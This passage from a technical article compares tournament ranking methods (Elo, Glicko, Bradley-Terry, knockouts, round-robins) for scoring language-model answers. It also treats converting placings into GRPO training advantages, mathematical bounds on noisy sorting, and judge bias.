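| B, C | 2 | 1516 | 1515 | 1576 |
| E, G | 1 | 1484 | 1485 | 1432 |
| F | 1 | 1484 | 1481 | 1349 |
| H | 0 | 1452 | 1455 | 1248 |

Elo only counts wins when it processes the matches in the order played. The Swiss system paired answers with equal records, which also had equal ratings, so each win added 16 points and each loss subtracted 16. A different K would change the gaps between ratings but not the ties. When the matches were processed in reverse order, some paired answers had unequal ratings, and Elo produced the same ranking as the full fit. But it put D only 1.5 points above B and C, whereas the fit put D 28 points above them.

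Elo ratings depend on match order even in a complete round-robin. If B, C and D start at 1500 and play only the three matches of their cycle, in the order B–C, C–D, D–B, their Elo ratings with K = 32 are 1498.5 for B, 1500.7 for C and 1500.8 for D. Starting the cycle with a different match would put a different answer last, although the Bradley-Terry fit rates all three equally.

Elo gives more weight to recent games, which makes sense in chess because players improve and decline. But finished answers don't change, and neither do the released versions of language models that people compare using Elo. In *Elo Uncovered*, Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) simulated 1,000 matches between two models and shuffled the order to test how much it affected the ratings. The better model's lead was stable when it won at least 60% of matches, but when it won 51% or 55%, a single order often gave misleading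 ratings, and a larger K made this worse. Human judgements of real models showed the same pattern, with a stable lead at 64% to 36% and volatile ratings at 51% to 49%.

Boubdir and colleagues recommend averaging over at least 100 random orders. *Style Over Substance* (2023), which used Elo to compare language models, averaged over 10,000. Averaging cannot correct a K that is too small. In one simulation by Boubdir and colleagues, model A beat B 75% of the time and B beat C 51% of the time. With K = 1, the average over 100 orders still put C 19 points above B, probably because losses to A had lowered B's rating and the small updates had not yet lowered C's to match. With K = 16, B was rated above C. For a fixed set of answers, fitting Bradley-Terry directly avoids shuffling and choosing K.

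### Uncertainty in Glicko and TrueSkill

An Elo rating of 1500 may come from a hundred matches or from none. Glicko, which Mark Glickman published in 1995, adds a rating deviation that measures how uncertain each rating is. Newcomers typically start at 1500 with a deviation of 350. Under the formulas in Tang and colleagues, a newcomer who beats another newcomer gains 162 points, and the winner's deviation falls to 290. If both players are rated 1500 but have deviations of 50, the winner gains only 7 points.

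Each match adds information according to

1 ÷ new deviation² = 1 ÷ old deviation² + (a constant) × g² × p(1 − p)

Here p is the expected score, and g is a factor below 1 that shrinks as the opponent's rating becomes more uncertain. The term p(1 − p) is 0.25 for an even match and 0.09 when one side has a 90% chance of winning, so an even match is nearly three times as informative. A match is also less informative when the opponent's rating is uncertain, since g² is 0.98 for a rating deviation of 50 but 0.45 for a deviation of 350. A developer with a few judge calls left could therefore use them on the answers with the most uncertain ratings, matching each with an answer of similar strength whose rating is well established. However, the developer would have to wait for earlier verdicts before choosing each match.

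TrueSkill, first published in 2006, also tracks uncertainty, but uses a normal distribution instead of the Elo curve. Its uncertainty falls more after an upset, whereas Glicko's deviation falls by the same amount whoever wins. Despite these differences, Elo, Glicko and TrueSkill made similarly accurate predictions on nearly all the data that Tang and colleagues tested.

### When the assumptions fail

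All these systems assume that one number per competitor can explain the results. Tang and colleagues tested the Bradley-Terry model on eight datasets of real matches, including chess, tennis, Go and votes from Chatbot Arena. They estimated extra predictors from half of the matches and tested whether adding them improved a Bradley-Terry fit to the other half. The predictors would add only noise if the model were correct, but they improved the fit significantly in all eight datasets. The evidence was weaker for Chatbot Arena, where the first set of predictors showed no violation of the model but a second set, designed to detect cycles, did.

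Elo still predicted results well. In tennis its average error was 0.624, where guessing 50% every time scores 0.693. A table of separate win rates for every pair, which can represent any cycle, scored 0.682. On Chatbot Arena, Elo scored 0.661 and the table 0.662. More complex methods generally did better only when the data were dense, often with more than 1,000 matches per competitor. A round-robin of eight answers has 28 matches, or 3.5 per answer, so a single group is unlikely to provide enough data to estimate a more complex model.

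Tang and colleagues also give a guarantee that holds even if the Bradley-Terry model is wrong or strengths change. With suitable step sizes, Elo's average error exceeds that of the best fixed Bradley-Terry strengths by at most a constant times √(N/T), for N competitors and T matches. This is reassuring for Chatbot Arena, where 129 models had played about 1.5 million matches and √(N/T) is 0.009. For eight answers and 28 matches it is 0.53, so the guarantee is nearly 60 times looser.

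A single number per competitor cannot represent a cycle. For a given set of matches, the Bradley-Terry fit depends only on how many each competitor won, so reversing all three verdicts in the cycle among B, C and D would leave every strength unchanged. Ratings can also conflict with head-to-head results when there is no cycle. Suppose X beats every opponent 51% of the time, while Y beats everyone except X 90% of the time. In a large round-robin, Y will have more wins and a higher rating, although X is the favourite in every match it plays.

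Drifting strengths affected Elo's predictions less. In simulations where win rates gradually changed and players met opponents with similar ratings, Elo still predicted reasonably well, while a more complex system that can represent cycles became much worse. Drift matters little within one group of finished answers, but non-random pairing still matters because Swiss and knockout formats choose opponents by their results.

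Tang and colleagues use five invented players, numbered from best to worst, to show how badly non-random pairing can distort a ranking. Only four pairs ever meet. Player 1 beats player 2 in 99% of matches, 2 beats 4 in 70%, 4 beats 5 in 51%, and 3 beats 5 in 99%. Since players 4 and 5 look almost equal, player 3's record against 5 seems far more impressive than player 2's record against 4. The fit therefore rates player 3 well above player 2 and gives 2 about a 2% chance of beating 3, although the true chance is 60%. Player 2 would also beat player 5 in 99% of matches, but they never meet. The ranking stays wrong even with infinitely many matches between these pairs. With 10,000 simulated matches, the 90% confidence intervals for players 2 and 3 were far apart and in the wrong order.

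## From final standing to training reward

Developers need a rule that turns final placings into numbers, because training depends on the size of the gaps between answers' scores as well as their order. The advantage multiplies an answer's effect on the model, so an answer with an advantage of 2 pushes the model twice as hard as it would with an advantage of 1. The choice of rule can therefore change which answers the model learns to repeat.

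### Four conversions

The simplest rule spaces the places evenly. Zhang and colleagues use

reward = 1 − (place − 1) ÷ (N − 1)

so the best answer receives 1 and the worst 0. For eight answers, GRPO turns these rewards into advantages of ±1.53, ±1.09, ±0.65 and ±0.22. Two other training methods, *From Absolute to Relative* (2026) and *RankBuffer* (2026), also space their rewards evenly.

A second rule uses the win rate:

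reward = matches won ÷ matches played

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, describe a version for a round-robin in which every win is worth 0.1.

The third rule adds up points from knockouts. Yang and colleagues run the knockout up to eight times, each with a new random draw, and give one point per win. They chose not to make later rounds worth more because that would add another setting to tune.

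The last rule uses the log-strength from a Bradley-Terry fit as the reward.

The table applies all four to the earlier example, in which the answers run from A (best) to H (worst) and the judge wrongly prefers D to B and G to F. The knockout points come from the single knockout, and the other columns come from the full round-robin. For the even ranks, alphabetical order breaks the tie among B, C and D. The fitted strengths use Newman's penalty.

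| Answer | Even ranks | Win rate | Knockout points | Fitted strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.53 | +1.57 | +2.02 | +1.64 |
| B | +1.09 | +0.67 | −0.83 | +0.61 |
| C | +0.65 | +0.67 | +0.12 | +0.61 |
| D | +0.22 | +0.67 | +1.07 | +0.61 |
| E | −0.22 | −0.22 | +0.12 | −0.18 |
| F | −1.09 | −1.12 | −0.83 | −1.05 |
| G | −0.65 | −0.67 | −0.83 | −0.59 |
| H | −1.53 | −1.57 | −0.83 | −1.65 |

Even ranks give B five times the advantage of D, although the two won equally often and their tie was broken alphabetically. If B, C and D each received the average of their three places, the even ranks would match the win rates exactly.

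The knockout's advantages are much steeper at the top. The winner receives 2.02, the finalist 1.07, each losing semi-finalist 0.12, and all four first-round losers −0.83, so B receives the same as H. Repeating the knockout averages out the luck of the draw, but the advantages remain steep at the top. With a perfect judge and endless repeats, the best answer would average 3 wins per knockout, the second 1.43 and the third 1.00. The eight advantages would then be 2.32, 0.61, 0.14, −0.21, −0.46, −0.64, −0.80 and −0.96. This order is correct, but the best answer would receive almost four times the advantage of the second, and training would make the fourth-best answer less likely.

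### What standardisation cancels

As shown earlier, GRPO's standardisation cancels any shift or change of scale that applies to a whole group. *RankBuffer* spreads its rewards from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1, which makes no difference. (Its advantages are about 6% smaller for another reason, a slightly different formula for the standard deviation.)

Yang and colleagues rescale their points so that the lowest total in each group becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

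rescaled reward = (points − lowest points) ÷ (highest points − lowest points)

This min-max rescaling only subtracts one constant and divides by another, so it cancels too. The knockout points 3, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 produce the same advantages with or without it.

The rescaling does matter once there is a second reward. Yang and colleagues add one point for every answer that follows the required format. Suppose A wins the knockout but breaks the format, while the other seven follow it. With rescaled points, A's total is 1 + 0, the same as a first-round loser's 0 + 1, and its advantage is −0.71, so training makes A less likely. With raw points, A's total is 3 and its advantage is +1.51, so training makes A more likely.

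The same effect may explain a puzzling result in *RRC*. Wang and colleagues varied the value of a win and found that the trained model did about equally well with values from 0.05 to 0.5 but gradually worse above 1. They suggest that large values amplify noise, but their proof shows that the value of a win cancels out when it is the only reward. A likelier cause is the format point they add when the model writes out its reasoning. At 0.1 per win, even seven wins are worth less than this point, whereas at 1 per win, a single win makes up for losing it.

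For tasks with a checkable answer, *From Absolute to Relative* starts from a right-or-wrong score and adds a correction for rank. An explicit parameter limits the size of the correction. If the limit is low enough, rank only separates answers with the same right-or-wrong score.

### Order preservation and margin awareness

Wang and colleagues want a reward to have two properties, order preservation and margin awareness. Order preservation means that the preferred of two answers must receive the higher reward. Margin awareness means that the difference between two rewards should be proportional to the difference in quality. Because GRPO cancels any constant shift or scale, a reward with both properties would produce exactly the same advantages as the true qualities.

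Evenly spaced rewards based on rank preserve the order of the final table, including any errors in it. Win rates also preserve it in a round-robin, because the table is ordered by wins. The verdicts among B, C and D form a cycle, so no set of rewards can agree with all of them, and win rates give all three the same reward.

Wang and colleagues propose a way to break such cycles. The judge compares each pair several times, and the method accepts the results one by one, starting with the most lopsided vote and skipping any result that would contradict those already accepted. In their pseudocode, each answer then earns 0.1 for every answer ranked below it. The rewards are therefore evenly spaced and don't reflect how many matches each answer won.

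A single knockout does not produce the correct order, because it ranked B and H equally. Fitted strengths and win rates give the same order in a round-robin, so they work equally well.

Margins are harder to preserve. Suppose seven answers have qualities of 0.90, 0.89 and so on down to 0.84, and the eighth is a failure at 0.20. Advantages computed from the true qualities would be between +0.51 and +0.24 for the seven good answers and −2.64 for the failure. With evenly spaced ranks, the failure gets only −1.53, and three of the good answers get negative advantages. The answer at 0.84 gets −1.09, so training discourages it even though it is almost as good as the best.

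Win rates only partly reflect how much better one answer is than another. Wang and colleagues say they capture these margins because a much better answer beats more opponents. But if the judge ranks the eight answers consistently, they win 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 matches however close they are in quality, so their win rates are evenly spaced. The gap between two answers' win rates then depends on how many other answers rank between them. Win rates reflect margins only when the judge is inconsistent, because similar answers then split their matches more evenly. Even then, one match per pair gives only weak evidence of how close two answers are.

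Fitted strengths suit this purpose best in principle, because a difference in log-strength corresponds to specific odds of winning. But they come from the same 28 verdicts, and their spacing depends partly on the penalty.

Preserving margins may also be unwise when the judge is unreliable. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) tested this with an image generator. A scoring model scored every image in a group, and training used either the scores or win rates calculated from pairwise comparisons of them. The win rates added no information and discarded the margins. Training on the scores made the images drift towards a dark style that the scoring model favoured, and converting the scores to win rates greatly reduced the drift. A plausible reason is that a score far above the others no longer earned extra reward. This evidence comes from images and a single scoring model, but it suggests that discarding margins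 can protect training from a judge's exaggerated preferences.

### Noise at full weight

A drawback of evenly spaced ranks is that they produce the same spread of advantages whether the answers differ greatly or not at all. If all eight answers are equally good and the judge picks winners at random, any strict order that results still gives advantages from +1.53 to −1.53.

Random pushes tend to cancel over many prompts, so they mostly make training slower and less stable. A consistent bias adds up instead. If the judge favors longer answers when quality is equal, every such group trains the model to write longer answers, and the push is as strong as in a group where the best answer deserved to win.

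Omitting the division by the standard deviation doesn't help with this problem, though it can help when marks are noisy. Eight evenly spaced rewards from 0 to 1 always have a standard deviation of 0.33, so omitting the division shrinks every group's update by the same factor.

Win rates, by contrast, are less spread out when the judge picks winners at random. With eight answers, the win counts have a standard deviation of 2.29 when the judge is consistent, but typically only 1.32 when it picks at random, because most answers then win three or four matches. Without dividing by the standard deviation, a group of random verdicts would therefore receive advantages about 58% as large as a group of consistent ones, or 42% as large with sixteen answers. A developer who drops the division has reason to keep the win rates as they are, since either even ranks or min-max rescaling would remove this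 difference.

*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes an extreme version of the problem in training a recommender, where the reward is the share of people who named a recommended item. If one list in a group contains an item that one person out of 40 named, and the other lists contain no named items, dividing by the standard deviation gives that list the same advantage as if all 40 people had named the item. In one experiment without length control, training with this reward broke down after about 850 steps. Training worked normally with length control and a different model, so the breakdown is a worst case.

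Allowing ties is a more direct remedy. If the judge declares every pair equal and the ranking keeps the ties, all the advantages are zero. Many ranking methods instead force a complete order. *RankBuffer* counts this as a strength, reporting that late in training its eight advantages were all distinct, while those from pointwise scores often clustered. But evenly spaced ranks give distinct advantages even for eight identical answers, and the distinctions are useful only if the order is right.

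### Why the reward curve shows no progress

Tournament rewards cannot show whether training is working, because their average is often the same whether the model improves or gets worse. Eight evenly spaced ranks always average 0.5. Win rates in a round-robin also average 0.5, since every match has one winner and one loser, and a single knockout with eight entrants always awards seven points in total.

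The average of rescaled points from repeated knockouts can change, but it depends on how the wins are spread within a group. It is low when one answer dominates and higher when several share the wins. The total reward may also rise because more answers follow the required format. Yang and colleagues therefore use the training reward only to check that the calculation is working normally.

The line stays flat even though the standard keeps changing. An answer that won five matches early in training may win two later, because the model's other answers have improved. Wang and colleagues show that the same happens when reference answers come from the current model, and argue that this changing standard makes training less stable. The effect on GRPO is probably smaller than their argument implies, because subtracting the group mean removes any decline that all eight answers share.

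The average win rate can track a model's improvement if every candidate is compared with a fixed opponent, such as a set of stored answers from an earlier model. It stops being informative once the model wins nearly every match.

### What a win-rate reward optimises

If the average reward cannot rise, it is unclear what training on win rates achieves. Gao and colleagues point out that the true gradient of a constant average is zero, yet GRPO still changes the model.

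Most of the answer comes from Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* In a group of two, the better answer always has an advantage of +1 and the worse −1, however large the gap in reward. Leaving aside the penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point, GRPO then maximises

2 × (chance that the new model's answer beats the previous model's answer) − 1

Vojnovic and Yun show that, as groups become very large, GRPO maximises the improvement in average reward over the previous model, divided by the standard deviation of the previous model's rewards. If the reward is the chance of beating the previous model, that model's own average reward is one half, so the improvement is the new model's chance of beating it minus one half. At both extremes of group size, a win-rate reward trains the model to beat its own recent answers.

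*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) introduced the idea of learning by such self-play, without assuming that a hidden quality score explains people's preferences. *REBEL* (2024) describes the procedure for language models. The model writes at least two answers, a judge compares each pair, and each answer's win rate becomes its reward. The reward changes at every step because the opponents do. In theory, the process approaches a minimax winner, a model that no other model can beat more than half the time. If B, C and D were the only possible answers, the minimax winner would write each of them a third of the time.

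GRPO may not settle there. Gao and colleagues prove that the update from this kind of reward is generally not the gradient of any objective, so there may be no quantity that improves at every step. In the cycle, a model that mostly writes B would learn to write D, which beats B, then C, which beats D, and then B again. Gao and colleagues also compare contests for relative reward to pay schemes studied by the economists Lazear and Rosen, in which workers are paid by rank and can gain when a colleague fails.

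When a single quality score explains the verdicts, cycles are not a problem, and better answers always have higher expected win rates. Even then, maximising the chance of winning differs from maximising average quality. Suppose a model can write cautiously, with a quality of 0.60 every time, or ambitiously, with a quality of 0.90 in 45% of attempts and 0.40 in the other 55%. Ambitious answers have a higher average quality, 0.625, but lose 55% of their matches against cautious ones. If the model cannot tell in advance which ambitious attempts will succeed, a win-rate reward trains the model to write cautiously.

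## Mathematical results on how many comparisons an accurate ranking needs

Errors in a ranking harm training, however the developer converts ranks into rewards. The number of comparisons required to produce a correct ranking depends on the kind of errors the judge makes.

### A judge that never errs

With a perfect judge, a knockout finds the best of N answers in N − 1 matches. No format can do it in fewer, because every other answer must lose at least once and each match has one loser. The second-best answer must be one of the log₂ N answers that lost directly to the winner, so finding it takes only a few more matches. In the earlier knockout, A beat B, C and D, so two more matches among those three would find the runner-up.

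A complete order takes many more comparisons. Eight answers have 8! = 40,320 possible orders, and m comparisons with two outcomes each can distinguish at most 2^m orders. Fifteen comparisons can distinguish only 32,768, so at least sixteen are necessary. For N answers, this lower bound grows like N log₂ N. In *Lower Bounds for Sorting 16, 17, and 18 Elements*, Stober and Weiß (2022) note that a known algorithm reaches the lower bound for up to eleven items, and they prove by computer search that sixteen items need 46 comparisons, one more than the lower bound.

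| Goal, with a perfect judge | N = 8 | N = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Best answer | 7 | 15 |
| Best and second-best | 9 | 18 |
| Complete order | 16 | 46 |
| For comparison, all pairs | 28 | 120 |

Neither the earlier Swiss tournament, with 12 matches, nor the seeded knockout, with 14, can reliably order eight answers, even with a perfect judge. Eight answers have 40,320 possible orders, and the wins and losses from 12 matches can distinguish at most 4,096 of them, or 10%. Fourteen matches can distinguish at most 41%. A judge that also scores the answers in each match provides extra information, which Zhang and colleagues can use to break ties.

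Training may not need a complete ranking. *Selecting the 7th Smallest of 16 Elements Takes Exactly 28 Comparisons* (Cremer, 2026) also shows that finding the eighth smallest of 16 takes either 28 or 29 comparisons. This separates the top half from the bottom half, which is enough to give every advantage the right sign if the rewards are evenly spaced.

Merge sort needs close to the minimum number of matches for a complete ranking. With eight answers, it sorts them in pairs, merges the pairs into fours by repeatedly comparing the best remaining answer of each, and merges the fours the same way, using at most 17 matches. If A beats C and C beats F, it saves a match by inferring that A ranks above F. Agrawal, Nguyen and Kiela apply the same inference to documents in *Principled Zero-shot Ranking Agents with Tournament Graphs*. Their method has a language model rank several documents at once,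 then infers further orderings from the results. The method used a seventh of the tokens that pairwise methods needed, with nearly the same quality. This inference is only safe when the verdicts are consistent, so the method treats documents that form a cycle as tied.

### Errors that replays can correct

Suppose the best answer wins each match with probability 0.8, and replaying a match gives an independent verdict. It wins an eight-entry knockout with probability 0.8³, or 0.51. If each pairing is best of three, it wins a pairing with probability 0.896 and the knockout with probability 0.72, and this takes 21 comparisons. The table also shows what happens when the number of replays changes from round to round.

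| Comparisons per pairing in rounds 1, 2 and 3 | Total comparisons | Chance that the best answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 7 | 0.51 |
| 3, 3, 3 | 21 | 0.72 |
| 5, 5, 5 | 35 | 0.84 |
| 1, 3, 5 | 15 | 0.68 |
| 5, 3, 1 | 27 | 0.68 |

Repeating each comparison in a knockout tournament adds fewer comparisons in later rounds because fewer pairings remain. *Computing with Noisy Information* (Feige, Raghavan and colleagues, 1994) analyses a knockout that decides each pairing by a single comparison in the first round, best of three in the second, best of five in the third, and so on. This schedule uses fewer than 3N comparisons for N entrants. If each comparison is correct 80% of the time, the best of 64 answers wins 63% of the time under this schedule and 26% of the time in a knockout with one comparison per pairing.

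Feige and colleagues prove how the cost grows when each comparison is right with at least a fixed probability above one half. If the method may fail with probability at most Q, then

comparisons to find the best answer: on the order of N log(1/Q)

comparisons to find the complete order: on the order of N log(N/Q)

Both bounds are tight, meaning that some method achieves them and none can do better by more than a constant factor. The number of comparisons per answer does not grow with the size of the group when finding the best answer, but it does when finding a complete order, because a larger group has more neighbouring pairs and all of them must be ordered correctly.

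Gu and Xu (2023), in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, found the exact constant for large N. If each comparison is wrong with probability e, sorting takes about

(1/I + 1/((1 − 2e) log₂((1 − e)/e))) × N log₂ N comparisons

where I = 1 + e log₂ e + (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) is the information in one verdict, measured in bits. At e = 0.2, a verdict carries only 0.28 bits, and sorting takes 4.4 times as many comparisons as with a perfect judge. For eight answers the formula gives 106 comparisons, nearly four round-robins. This is only a rough guide, since without noise the formula gives 24 comparisons where 16 are enough.

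These results don't apply when two answers are nearly equal and the judge's verdict is close to a coin toss. Falahatgar, Pichapati and colleagues (2017), in *Maximum Selection and Ranking under Noisy Comparisons*, handle this case by accepting any answer that the best one beats with probability at most ½ + ε. They assume two conditions on each answer's edge over a worse one, meaning its probability of winning minus one half. If X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then X's edge over Z must be at least as large as the larger of X's edge over Y and Y's edge over Z, and no larger than their sum. The Bradley-Terry model meets both conditions.

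Their method is a knockout that replays each pairing until the winner is clear or a limit is reached, with higher limits in later rounds. With failure probability δ, it needs on the order of (N/ε²) log(1/δ) comparisons, which is optimal up to a constant factor. A complete ranking with the same tolerance needs at least on the order of (N log N)/ε² comparisons. Earlier work they cite shows that, without conditions on the win probabilities, both tasks take on the order of N² comparisons, the same growth as a round-robin.

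Constant factors matter greatly for small groups. With eight answers and ε and δ both set to 0.1, the knockout procedure of Falahatgar and colleagues allows up to about 49,000 comparisons in total. A pairing stops much earlier when one answer is clearly better, but the guarantee is of little practical use at this size.

*Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) uses repeated judgments to decide each comparison in a sorting algorithm, and allows a higher risk of error on pairs that take many judgments to settle. Its guarantee concerns the order the same algorithm would produce if every comparison returned the true winner of that pair. If the true pairwise results form a cycle, a different algorithm may produce a different order.

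### Errors that return every time

A judge that always chooses its most likely next word gives the same verdict every time for the same prompt. Best-of-three then takes three times as many comparisons, but the best answer's chance of winning stays at 0.51. Swapping the two answers creates a different prompt and may change the verdict, but two answers can be ordered in only two ways.

Braverman and Mossel (2007), in *Noisy sorting without resampling*, study errors that are independent between pairs but stay the same when a pair is compared again. Under such errors, even a full round-robin cannot reliably recover the true order. Suppose every verdict among eight answers is wrong with probability 0.2. Suppose also that someone already knows which two answers rank first and second, which two rank third and fourth, and so on, but not the order within each pair. Only the direct verdict between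 the two answers in a pair helps to order them, because every other verdict is equally likely either way. The chance of ordering all four pairs correctly is 0.8⁴, so no method can recover the exact order more than 41% of the time. For sixteen answers the limit is 17%.

An approximate order is still possible. Braverman and Mossel choose the order that contradicts the fewest verdicts and measure each answer's displacement, which is how many places it lands from its true position. With high probability, the total displacement grows only in proportion to N and the largest in proportion to log N. On the order of N log N comparisons are enough. *An Optimal Sorting Algorithm for Persistent Random Comparison Faults* (Geissmann, Leucci and colleagues, 2025) proves that no method can improve on either growth rate. It also gives a fast algorithm that achieves both when all pairs have the same error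 rate and that rate is below one in four.

These guarantees provide no information about a ranking of eight answers. At an error rate of 0.2, the constant in Braverman and Mossel's bound on the largest displacement exceeds two million, but an answer can be at most seven places from its correct position. Their ranking rule is still easy to use for eight answers because a computer can check all 40,320 orders. In the earlier round-robin, three orders tie for the fewest contradictions because of the cycle among B, C and D.

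The best ranking rule also depends on how errors are distributed. If every pair has a 0.2 error rate, counting wins in a round-robin of eight answers puts two neighbouring answers in the right order 54% of the time, ties them 22% of the time and reverses them 24% of the time. Their direct match would be right 80% of the time. Matches against the other six answers provide no information about which neighbour is better, so they only add noise. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the better neighbour is also more likely to beat each of the other six, so those matches help show which is better.

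Real judges probably behave more like the Bradley-Terry model in one respect, since they find close pairs harder to judge than distant ones. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that changed verdicts on close pairs average out over many comparisons, while errors on distant pairs do more harm because they shrink the estimated differences in strength and worsen the ranking.

Judges that sample their verdicts can make both kinds of error. Suppose a judge is right 95% of the time on three quarters of pairs and 35% of the time on the rest. Its average accuracy is 80%, so the best answer again wins a plain knockout with probability 0.51. With many replays of each match, the majority verdict is right on the first three quarters of pairs and wrong on the rest, so the best answer's chance of winning falls to 0.75³, or 0.42. The chance falls because replays remove the random verdicts that sometimes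 favor the better answer when the judge usually prefers the worse one.

A bias that affects many pairs in the same way is worse than independent errors. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove that, with unlimited comparisons, a ranking that ignores the bias orders answers by

true quality + strength of the bias × amount of the favoured feature

If the judge favours elaborate answers, an elaborate answer ranks above a better plain one whenever the bias exceeds the difference in quality, and more comparisons make this wrong order more certain.

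Adding a term for the judge's bias toward elaborate answers to the Bradley-Terry model does not separate that bias from quality. Raising the quality of every elaborate answer by some amount and lowering the bias by the same amount leaves every chance of winning unchanged. On 48 sets of real verdicts, Xu and colleagues found that even 26 times as many comparisons provided no information about how much was quality and how much was bias. Showing the judge plain and elaborate versions of the same content does provide that information. Position bias is easier to estimate because the same two answers can appear in either order.

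### Counting wins over randomly chosen pairs

Shah and Wainwright (2015), in *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, study the simplest ranking method, which compares random pairs and counts wins. They assume independent verdicts but no Bradley-Terry model or other pattern in the chances of winning. The true order is defined by each answer's chance of beating a randomly chosen member of the group, where a match against itself counts as one half. The method makes r passes through all the pairs and compares each pair with probability p on each pass. Counting wins gives the complete order, with a failure probability of at most 1/N¹³, if neighbouring answers' chances all differ by at least

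8 × √(log N ÷ (N × p × r))

N × p × r is roughly the number of comparisons per answer, so detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many comparisons. If the 8 in the condition is replaced by 1/7, every method will choose the wrong top group at least one time in seven for some win probabilities that meet the condition. Counting wins is therefore optimal up to a constant factor, but the gap it needs could be as large as 56 times the smallest gap that any method can reliably detect, which corresponds to more than 3,000 times as many comparisons.

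In a round-robin of eight, the condition requires a gap of 4.1 between probabilities, which is impossible because probabilities can't differ by more than 1. With a perfect judge, the gaps are 1/8, and the theorem would require over 1,000 round-robins, or about 30,000 comparisons, to guarantee the correct order, even though a single round-robin already produces it.

When every pair has the same error rate, the gaps shrink as the group grows, and the number of comparisons that suffices grows in proportion to N³ log N. *How to Choose a Champion* finds similar growth for sports leagues, where each team must play on the order of N² games, or about N³ games in total, before the best team is almost sure to win. Sorting needs far fewer comparisons because it chooses each one based on earlier results, while random pairing uses many comparisons on answers that are far apart.

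Shah and Wainwright's tests on real data are more informative for small groups. Online workers compared distances between cities, the pitch of piano notes and the number of spelling mistakes in texts. The three sets contained 16, 10 and 8 items, and 17%, 20% and 40% of the verdicts were wrong. Counting wins was consistently more accurate at finding the top quarter than a more complex method based on the Bradley-Terry model. But each set had between 184 and 408 comparisons, far more than one round-robin provides.

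### Choosing among language-model answers

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models*, apply similar mathematics to problems with right and wrong answers. A language model writes N answers, and a knockout with K comparisons per pairing chooses one. If each answer is right with probability at least g, and the judge prefers the right answer to a wrong one with probability at least c, where c exceeds one half for every such pair, then

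chance of a wrong final answer ≤ (1 − g)^N + ⌈log₂ N⌉ × e^(−2K(c − ½)²)

The first term is the chance that all N answers are wrong, and the second bounds the chance that a right answer loses along the way. The condition on c excludes judges that consistently prefer the wrong answer on some pairs, such as the judge in the last example. The second term is also a very loose bound. With eight answers and c = 0.8, it falls below 0.28 only at K = 14, although the earlier calculation gave a failure chance of 0.28 with three comparisons per pairing.

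Another of their theorems keeps K fixed and increases N. If a share s of the answers entering a round is right, the expected share among the winners is at least

s + (2c − 1) × s(1 − s)

where c is now the accuracy of the majority vote over K comparisons. Starting from 30% right answers and c = 0.8, the winner is right with probability 0.72 in a field of eight, 0.84 in a field of sixteen and 0.96 in a field of 64. By contrast, the chance that the single best answer wins falls from 0.51 to 0.41 and 0.26 as the field grows. Larger fields help when any right answer will do, because when two right answers meet, one always survives. *Randomness in Competitions* (2012) finds a related effect in sport. Unless games are pure chance, the champions of larger knockouts tend to rank higher relative to the field.

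Chen and colleagues also analyse a league, in which each answer meets K random opponents and the highest win rate decides. The league tolerates wrong preferences on particular pairs, provided that some right answers have a higher average win rate than every wrong answer. If the difference is at least D, and the model writes such strong right answers with probability at least h, then

chance of a wrong final answer ≤ (1 − h)^N + 2N e^(−KD²/8) + 2N e^(−(N−1)D²/8)

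This bound guarantees nothing at the usual group sizes. Even if D were 1, its largest conceivable value, the last term would be 6.7 for eight answers and 4.9 for sixteen, and an upper limit above 1 does not constrain a probability.

In their experiments on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions, a mixture of two models improved from 45% to 55% with a knockout among 64 answers, and to 53% with a league of sixteen. The two formats performed about equally well on the same answers. In the league, accuracy stopped improving once each answer had been compared with four or five of its fifteen possible opponents. This does not show that four opponents, the number each answer gets in a Swiss tournament of sixteen, are enough to rank all sixteen answers, because the opponents were random and the goal was to choose one right answer.

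### Rounds and the rest of the order

Most of these bounds count comparisons but not sequential rounds. Merge sort needs at most 17 comparisons in up to 11 rounds for eight answers, and at most 49 comparisons in up to 26 rounds for sixteen. A round-robin takes one round, even if every pairing is replayed a fixed number of times, because the replays can run at the same time. Chen and colleagues' league also takes one round. Feige and colleagues prove that sorting can be done in on the order of log N rounds, but this bound omits a constant factor that could outweigh the savings in a small group.

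Finding the winner also provides little information about what rewards the other answers should get. A knockout with five comparisons per pairing uses more comparisons than a round-robin, yet counting its wins still leaves four answers tied for last. Theorems about recovering the exact order set too strict a standard, because they count a swap of sixth and seventh place as a complete failure, even though in training it changes two advantages only slightly.

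Displacement is the more useful measure for training. With evenly spaced rewards, moving an answer by one place changes its advantage by 0.44 in a group of eight and 0.22 in a group of sixteen. When persistent errors are independent, the average displacement stays bounded as the group grows, so each misplaced answer should distort training less in a larger group. Going from eight answers to sixteen may reduce the distortion by less than half, because average displacement can still rise at these sizes. A round-robin of sixteen also needs more than four times as many comparisons as a round-robin of eight.

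## Mathematical results on manipulation and cycles

The results on accuracy assume that wrong verdicts are unintentional. In sport, a team may also lose on purpose because it benefits from losing. Mathematicians have worked out how much competitors can gain this way under different rules. The gain depends heavily on cycles, which language-model judges can produce even without dishonesty.

### Fixing a match

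*Condorcet-Consistent and Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules* (Schneider, Schvartzman and Weinberg, 2016) defines a tournament rule as a map from the results of all possible matches to a winner, who may be chosen at random. A competitor that beats all the others is a Condorcet winner, as A is in the eight-answer example. A rule is Condorcet-consistent if it always selects the Condorcet winner when there is one, and monotone if losing a match never raises the loser's chance of winning the tournament.

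Knockouts and round-robins decided by number of wins are monotone, meaning that an answer never does worse by winning a match. In the Swiss system, an answer can gain by losing, because a worse record brings weaker opponents. Suppose the eight answers start with the matches A–B, C–D, E–H and G–F. If E beats H, it may meet A and D next, lose to both and finish with one win. If E loses to H, it may meet F and G, beat both and finish with two wins.

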